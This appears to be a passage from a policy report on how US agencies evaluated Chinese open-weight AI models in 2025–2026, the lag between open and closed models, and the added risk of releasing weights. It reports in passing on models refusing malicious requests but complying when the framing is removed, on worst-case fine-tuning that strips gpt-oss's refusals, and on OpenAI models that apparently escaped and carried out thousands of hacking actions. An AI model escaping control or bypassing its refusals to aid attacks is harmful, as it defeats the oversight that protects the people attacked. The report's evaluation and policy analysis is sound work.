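### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025. It then published evaluations of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 in September.

The best documented of these is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had published the weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai had no way to alter or filter the answers. It then compared the model with closed American ones on nine benchmarks. Five of them show where the gap lay (the scores are percentages):

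| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
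| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve hard school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The open-weight model was nearly level on science questions and mathematics, but those benchmarks had little room left to separate the models. It was well behind in hacking and large programming tasks, which matter more for security.

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how hard each task is and how able each model is at the same time, so that officials can compare models given different tests. On CAISI's scale, a model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time. By this method, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four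 months older.

The NTIA's recommendations also left open whether to test American companies' closed models with or without the filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI switched the filters off, which is necessary when the results are used to forecast what open-weight models will be able to do. It didn't remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so it treated its findings on misuse as a lower bound.

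GLM-5.2's refusals did little to limit its use for hacking. The model turned down most of 30 openly malicious requests, but when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without that framing, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI's biology test measured only whether a model complied and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct. The test therefore shows weak safeguards, but not whether the model would help anyone make a weapon, which was the question in the NTIA's template.

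### What the tests found from one model to the next

The series began with modest results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025. It published the findings on 12 December, five weeks after Moonshot released the model. On CVE-Bench, which involves exploiting known software flaws, the model solved 50.5% of the tasks, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, 26.7% for the original DeepSeek R1 and 66.7% for the closed Claude Opus 4. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Kimi did no better than DeepSeek V3.1, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss beat both.

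Besides hacking, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Its answers agreed with about 26% of them when testers asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A month after release, the model had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. The NTIA had listed access and adoption among its ten factors, and this is one of the few figures the government published for that factor.

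DeepSeek V4 Pro was a larger step. In April 2026 CAISI found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Digital Today reported that it was level with GPT-5 from August 2025 and about 200 points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If those points are on CAISI's usual scale, DeepSeek's model would have about a 76% chance of solving a task that Kimi K2.5 solves half the time.

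The Kimi K3 test is the closest match to what the NTIA had proposed, because it came before the weights were public. Moonshot opened the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute, reported the results on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 had given 21.4%, so small differences between its publications mean little.) Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

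The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it access.

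That assessment compares a new release with closed models and with the best open-weight model already available, which are two of the comparisons in the NTIA's definition of marginal risk. It covers ability, not harm. Haste also limited the assessment. The overall hacking estimate for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark because Moonshot's hosting restricted what the testers could run. No decision depended on the result. Moonshot is a Beijing company, and a bad result on 23 July would have left the US government with four days and no obvious way to stop the release.

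Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

Together, the evaluations amount to monitoring. CAISI repeated them every few months, and later ones appeared within weeks of a model's release or, for Kimi K3, before the weights were released. They cover less than the NTIA wanted. They are strongest on hacking, they test models but not people using them, and CAISI attached no thresholds to them.

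### A threshold that nobody outside can see

In 2026 the administration ordered a threshold. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Lewis Brisbois, a new generation of leading models prompted the order.

Section 3 of the order contains most of the parts of one entry in the NTIA's portfolio. The indicator is a benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The threshold is the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director and others. Once a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with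 officials to choose which partners get it early, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can prepare. A separate section directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The NTIA would have classed this as a downstream measure, like the faster repairs in the illustrative hacking grid.

The order is also better than the NTIA's report in that it gives each job to a named official and sets deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

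It differs from the plan in other ways:

- The benchmarking process is classified. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- It covers hacking only. There is no matching indicator for biological weapons or for sexual abuse imagery, where the NTIA had found the clearest harm.
- Every step is voluntary for the developer. Section 3 states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or permission for publishing a model.
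- The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the NTIA has none.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on them and a list of useful hacking tasks would interest attackers. Those reasons are weaker for the threshold, which companies need to know to plan. Under the order, a developer can only ask the government whether its own model qualifies.

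Section 3 covers models based on what they can do. It doesn't mention open weights, and none of its provisions depend on whether the developer intends to publish them. Officials excluded open-weight models two months later, when they turned the order into a working framework.

### The framework of August 2026

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August. They showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies at the White House on 4 August but didn't publish it. Outsiders learned about it from people whom officials had briefed. Also on 4 August, Hugging Face published its analysis of the break-in by OpenAI's escaped models, which counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, as Mitchell reported.

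The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, but Axios reported that nobody at the briefings got a clear definition of either condition. During the review, officials would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. The White House divided the work among several offices. It wasn't clear who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments. Fortune reported that companies were to hand over models close to their final form.

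Late testing works well as an indicator because the final model is the one people will use. But 30 days is a short time to find out what a new model can do and decide how to respond, and the NTIA had hoped to have months.

The review exempted open-weight models, for reasons that Oktenli and others defended, so it missed the releases that nobody can undo. Fortune pointed out that these include the models Washington worries about most. Axios reported that Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer anyway, so in practice the exemption affected American developers of open-weight models, who could have submitted their models before release and whom officials could have reached.

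Critics objected more to the framework's secrecy than to its content. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by 9 September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan also noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The companies most likely to publish weights were therefore among those who knew least about the rules, although the rules exempted them. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

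### Whether the exemption ended

Wired reported in August that the White House was preparing to cover open-weight models once they matched the leading ones. PYMNTS and other outlets repeated the claim, but they relied on Wired's report, so their coverage doesn't corroborate it.

By 5 December 2026 there was no public sign that the White House had made the change. This is weak evidence that it hadn't, because an unpublished framework can change without an announcement, and only the companies that officials brief would know.

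GLM-5.3, which Anthropic compared with its own Mythos Preview, was the sort of model the reported change seemed to describe. But its developer, Z.ai, was unlikely to volunteer for a review, since the Commerce Department has it on its Entity List of foreign companies subject to export restrictions. For a model like this, the government's realistic choices are to test it after release, as CAISI did, or to change how Americans use it.

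### The House chairmen's study

Members of Congress took up the second possibility. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models in American business. Their staff obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security companies, and drew on a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

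The chairmen find that companies across the economy already use these models, and that much of the use is hard to track because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. They also find that businesses choose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. In their view, much of China's progress comes from copying the outputs of American models, and Beijing supports the free distribution as a way to make other countries dependent. They add that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

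These findings deserve some caution. The chairmen say in the foreword that they were looking for a repeat of the Huawei affair, in which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove Chinese telecommunications equipment. Documents from three companies can show how those companies chose their models but not how common the choice is. If the use is hard to track, the chairmen can't know its extent precisely either. The most secure finding is probably that nobody has a good count, which points to a gap in the monitoring. The NTIA had wanted the government to track how widely people use each model, but more than two years later two committees had to ask companies one at a time.

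The study's recommendations fall under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defences, penalize illicit copying, and set lasting rules with allies. The recommendations would keep the Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

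A rule of that kind limits who may use published weights, whereas the NTIA, at President Biden's request, had considered limiting who may publish them. It can work after a release and needs no cooperation from the Chinese developer. It would not stop criminals from using the models, because it applies only through federal contracts. The chairmen worried mainly about dependence and hidden behaviour in legitimate products, while the NTIA worried mainly about misuse by people who deliberately choose a dangerous model.

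### Looking for the portfolio

No agency has published a portfolio of the kind the NTIA designed, though several efforts come close. The 2024 taskforce had the right membership. CAISI has the measurements but no thresholds. Executive Order 14409 called for a threshold and some responses, but only for one risk, and it is not public whether the NSA has finished the work.

Some of what is missing could exist in secret. The intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy have always classified their judgements about weapons, and it would be surprising if nobody there had asked how much current models help in making them. The chairmen's study has a classified annex. A private assessment of biological risk, with a threshold for raising an alarm, is quite possible, so the lack of a public one proves little.

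Other parts of the plan could not have been carried out in secret. The government would need a public rule or a law to compel companies to accept audits or to restrict the publication of weights. Grants for outside researchers leave a record, and a department can't coordinate a programme with companies that don't know about it. When there is no public trace of these measures, the government most likely didn't take them.

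By the same test, the government's readiness to act is mixed. In June 2026 it abruptly issued an export-control order covering Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to Tech Brew, so it can move quickly against a closed American product. But Anthropic holds the weights of those models and can comply with such an order. No comparable action is on record for open-weight models, and the order was improvised, whereas the NTIA wanted responses chosen in advance.

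Others have filled part of the gap. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own hacking tasks and simulated networks. The research group Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones, in work such as Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These results are public, so anyone can use them to check the government. But none of these groups can decide on a response, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome.

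The table sets the NTIA's recommendations against the position in December 2026.

| What the NTIA recommended | What exists | Result | Could there be more in private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of leading closed models | CAISI tests them with filters off; voluntary reviews of up to 30 days before release | Done in part | Yes, since the review results are not public |
| Compulsory audits and disclosure where needed | Biden's reporting requirement ended in January 2025; the 2026 order's section on leading models authorises no compulsory licensing | Not done | Unlikely, because this takes a public rule |
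| Tests of open-weight models before release | One published case, Kimi K3, four days ahead of the promised date | Done in part | Possibly, through informal arrangements with American developers |
| Research on risks | Hacking studies by CAISI, UK AISI, Anthropic and Epoch AI | Done in part, much of it by others | Yes, especially on weapons |
| A portfolio of risks with indicators and thresholds | A classified benchmark and threshold for hacking, ordered in June 2026 | No public sign of a portfolio | Yes |
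| Measuring the policymaking runway | CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro; separate estimates by UK AISI and Barry | Done, partly by others | Officials may track it more closely than they publish |
| Benchmarks for dangerous abilities | Good ones for hacking; for biology, a published test of refusals only | Done in part | Yes |
| Specialist staff | The Action Plan called for recruiting researchers; the 2026 order expanded a federal hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists | Done in part, with no published count of people working on open weights | Yes |
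| Readiness to restrict weights | No prepared responses; the August framework disclaims any restriction on released open models | No public sign | Legal planning perhaps, but any rule would have to be public |
| Encouraging openness meanwhile | The Action Plan's endorsement, and the NTIA's own task of promoting adoption | Done in part | Little reason for secrecy |

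## How much warning closed models give

The NTIA's plan to wait depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in closed models, early enough for officials to act before open-weight models catch up. Several groups have since measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. All of them find a gap, but their estimates for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, range from 3.4 months to almost 7.

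### How researchers measure the lag

The most direct way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to compare the dates when each first reached the same benchmark score. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, does this for 17 benchmarks, usually at intervals of five percentage points. For example, OpenAI's closed model o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each score. From about 110 such pairs of dates, the post estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

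Epoch AI instead combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months on this index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) raised the estimate to four months, or 8 points, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

There are two ways to convert points on the index into months, and they can give different answers. One is to count the time since a closed model passed the open model's score. On Epoch AI's list, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. The other is to divide the gap in points by the rate at which closed models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4, about 7.8 points higher.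 According to Epoch AI, the best closed score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 7.8 points represent 6.6 months of progress. The second figure is larger because Gemini 3 Pro exceeded Kimi's score by almost two points. If closed models had improved steadily and not in jumps, they would have passed 151.6 about a month and a half sooner.

Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to nine months of progress at the same rate. Errors that affect all models alike would cancel out in a comparison, but some errors probably differ between models.

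CAISI also uses item response theory to place models on one scale. It compares American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open-weight ones, but in 2026 the two comparisons were nearly equivalent.

Computation used in training is a much worse guide to how much warning closed models give. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, little more than a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. An official who watched only the size of training runs would have expected far more warning than there was.

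### Why the estimates disagree

The lag in hacking matters more for warning than the average lag across all subjects. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI trusted the network result less because it had fewer networks than tasks.

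*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a lower estimate for the same model, based on a general index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. The table lists the estimates for three models.

| Open-weight model | Who measured it | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, from DeepSeek's own figures | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
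| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | General index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the spread. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had reported and eight months behind on CAISI's own, which CAISI had chosen before it saw any results. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on school mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by failing to filter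 them out of the training data, which makes a model look more able than it is.

Private tests can also underrate open-weight models. Testers often use outside companies to host these models, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and it thought its results slightly understated their abilities. Private tests may therefore overstate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, though public tests probably understate it.

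These methods start from a new open-weight model and measure how long ago a closed model reached the same level. Officials need to know how long open-weight models will take to match a new closed model, which nobody can measure until one does. Past lags may be a poor guide if closed models have just made an unusual jump. UK AISI made this reservation about its own figures, noting that they did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

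### How the lag has changed since 2024

Commenters who advised the NTIA in 2024 put open models' lag behind closed ones at six months to a year, or at about a year and a half. By the LessWrong post's method, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. Epoch's estimate also rose, from three months to four, but the change is too small to show a trend. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch's 90% interval for the 2026 gap was 7 to 11 points, and the 2025 gap had been about 7.

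The lag between closed and open-weight models may have shortened in hacking. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. In October 2026 Barry found a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, but with different tests, so the figures do not show that the lag has grown again.

In almost every estimate since 2025, open-weight models are less than ten months behind closed ones, and in most they are less than eight months behind. That lag is near the bottom of the range the NTIA heard in 2024.

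### Hacking: from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the NTIA's assumption because Anthropic thought the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

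In late July open-weight models still looked far behind, since Kimi K3 had fallen well short of the best closed models in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Three weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own figures, in which the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks after the launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

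In September, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Their tests put GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview at building exploits, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

Other measurements imply a longer lag. Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months would place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Irregular had first seen this progression in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December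 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some hacking scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on a version of the code it remembered from training. Comparing the two versions helps reveal the flaw, but this would not work on code the model had never seen. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear whether memory makes the lag look shorter or longer.

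These results are compatible if GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in building exploits but stayed further behind in the rest of hacking. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI does not sell models, and its *Open-weight models* also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. Five months is a reasonable estimate of how much warning closed models give of exploit building, and the warning could be longer for complete attacks.

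Defenders used that time while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues reported that defenders with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic needed no government rule to restrict the model, and defenders could start at once. A government restriction on open-weight models needs a longer warning because officials have to write it first.

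### Biology: a warning that nobody has followed up in public

The companies' first warnings about biology came a year before Mythos Preview. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution and treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" on OpenAI's scale for biology. Neither company had shown that its model would enable an attack.

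No published test seems to show when, or whether, an open-weight model reached the same level in biology. General ability is a rough substitute. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B passed Claude Opus 4 in July 2025, two months after Opus 4 came out. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with the same precautions, led open-weight models for more than eight months, until Kimi K2.6 passed it in April 2026. A model can do well on the index without knowing much virology, so these dates show only when it became urgent to find out whether open-weight models had reached that level in biology.

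The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk, put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If that is roughly right, open-weight models had by mid-2026 overtaken the closed models that first led companies to take precautions against biological risks.

The monitoring plan did badly in this case, although the warning was not especially short. Closed developers publicly reported a possible danger, with dates, and officials then had at least several months to decide what result in an open-weight model would worry them and to test for it. CAISI's published biology test of GLM-5.2 measured only how willing the model was to answer. If the government did more than this, it has not published the results.

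### What shortens the lag

A developer can train its model on the answers of a better one. The answers are examples of good solutions, and the better model's developer has already paid to find out which methods work. Some researchers suspect that Z.ai did this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 when it made GLM-5.2, according to thenote.app's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a summary of an Axios story. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so if they are right, Z.ai needed less than eight weeks.

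This kind of copying requires access, so the date of a closed model's public launch matters. Competitors can't easily copy a model that only a few trusted organisations use. Withholding Mythos Preview may therefore have lengthened the lag, though by mid-June Anthropic was also selling Claude Fable 5, which Z.ai could in principle have used.

A developer that already has a capable base model, the product of the long first stage of training, can also improve it cheaply in a short second stage. Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months by training the same base model further, as Abdullahi explained in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A government watching for large new training runs would have missed this improvement.

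People who want to run a model at home have to wait longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. Criminals who can rent more powerful computers don't have to wait for models that small.

### What hides the warning

All these estimates measure from the date a company announces or releases a closed model, but the company has usually been testing it for some time by then. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch infers that the true lag is probably longer than the published one because closed developers keep their best models unpublished. In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. Officials would have eight months of warning if they were told in January, but only five if they learned of the model at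 its release. The voluntary 30-day review of 2026 can recover only some of that difference.

Secrecy also reduces the warning outsiders get. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in hacking, but kept the finding internal until July 2026. By then it had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in newer models, so the older figure was already out of date when companies and legislators learned it. Outsiders may likewise never learn that a closed model has crossed the NSA's classified threshold.

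Some open-weight models have no closed forerunner. Nobody could have forecast the biological model Evo by testing chatbots. The same may become true of hacking. The Next Web reported that Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that specialise in finding vulnerabilities in code. To anticipate models like these, officials would have to watch who is collecting dangerous data and what specialist laboratories plan to publish.

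Users can also add abilities to an open-weight model after its release, so a model that starts below a threshold may cross it two months later.

### Is there time to make a rule?

The time to spare is the lag between closed and open models, minus the time officials need to test a closed model, decide what to do and make a rule. Testing is fairly quick. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 after 22 days and its joint findings on Kimi K3 after 7, though it did not have to determine how much harm either model would add.

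Making the rule takes longer. Officials took two months to produce the 2026 framework, which is close to a minimum because it was voluntary, unpublished and written to a presidential deadline. The consultation that led to the NTIA's report took nine months and produced only advice. The Commerce Department's plan for compulsory reporting was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order, almost fifteen months after Biden signed it.

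The table assumes one month for testing and one for deciding. It shows how many months then remain before an open-weight model arrives, and a negative number means the rule comes too late. A lag of 4 months is Epoch's average for 2026, 5 is roughly the time from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3, 7 is the top of UK AISI's recent range for hacking, and 10 is the top of its range for 2025.

| Time to make the rule | Total time needed | Lag of 4 months | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |
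|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because officials drafted it beforehand | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 months, like the 2026 framework | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 months (invented) | 6 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 months, like the NTIA's consultation | 11 | −7 | −6 | −4 | −1 |

A rule made as quickly as the 2026 framework would usually arrive in time, though with a lag of four months it would take effect on the day of the release. A rule that took as long as the NTIA's consultation would always be late.

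The four lags give a rough range for *d*, the chance that monitoring warns the government in time to restrict a release. Suppose the lags are equally likely and a rule that arrives on the day a lag ends is too late. A rule that takes two months to make would then be in time in 75% of cases, one that takes four months in 50%, and one that takes nine months in none. The danger must also appear first in a closed model, and someone must test for it and report it. If that happens 80% of the time, which is a guess, *d* is 60%, 40% or zero. For hacking, a reasonable range is zero to 60%, with the lower half more likely because governments seldom make a binding rule in two months. The figure should be lower for biology while nobody publishes tests of what open-weight models can do there, and it is close to zero for specialised models like Evo.

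The range is uncertain because it is based on one clear test of a restricted ability, a handful of lag estimates that share some benchmarks, and a guess about how often the danger appears in closed models first. Because it also includes 50%, the threshold below which early restriction was the better choice in the earlier example, assuming that restriction prevented all the harm, it doesn't show which of the two policies is better.

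The top row of the table is more reliable. If a rule were drafted beforehand, officials would have at least two months to spare at every lag in the table, and *d* would be 80% on the same guess.

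## What has been learned about the added risk since 2024

In 2024 the NTIA found clear added harm only in sexual abuse imagery, and it thought there was too little evidence on weapons, hacking and foreign states to justify restrictions. Since then, developers have compared new open-weight models with those already available, and researchers have run trials to see whether AI helps beginners with biology. The evidence on hacking, sexual abuse imagery and foreign states comes mostly from tests, counts and individual cases.

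### OpenAI's worst-case test

One of the most direct measurements of marginal risk came from OpenAI, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so testing only the published version would have revealed little about misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore made a version like one a capable attacker might make, which no longer refused requests and had extra training in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

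The altered version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally scored higher than three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), but it had a clear lead on only one test, which asks why a laboratory procedure went wrong. On most tests, an existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

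In hacking, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless the testers gave it hints. The researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3 in these tests, so the results don't show how much it added to what the open-weight models of the time could do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model fell short of "High" capability. In biology, a model with "High" capability would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

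Under the NTIA's conditions, the study gives qualified support to the conclusion that the added risk in biology is small. The comparison with o3 probably understates what open weights add, because Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what attackers could get by jailbreaking it. Someone who can't jailbreak a closed model would gain more from gpt-oss. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the added risk, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. The study didn't measure what people could do with a search engine, so it doesn't show how much risk gpt-oss adds beyond older technology.

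The results came before the weights were public, as the NTIA had wanted, but they came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a more worrying account of the same scores. On a test of practical knowledge that is rarely published, gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model, and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of human experts. So gpt-oss added little risk partly because the models people could already download were so capable.

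### How the baseline rises

Other developers have since used the same argument. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justified releasing a Meta programming model because its biology scores were no higher than those of similar open models, including gpt-oss. In November 2026 the American developer Reflection rated its open-weight model Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines the rating to mean that a model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand the threats relative to comparable open-weight models. A small trial comparing Beam's uplift with Kimi K3's found no statistically significant difference.

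Each judgement may be correct, but the models used as the baseline have changed. Within a year, gpt-oss was part of the baseline for Meta's model, and Reflection could compare Beam with Kimi K3, a much more capable model than those OpenAI had used. Small trials add to the problem because they often miss modest differences.

Wallace and colleagues foresaw this and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also expected that even small open models might reach "High" capability if progress continued at its current pace.

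### Whether AI helps novices with biology

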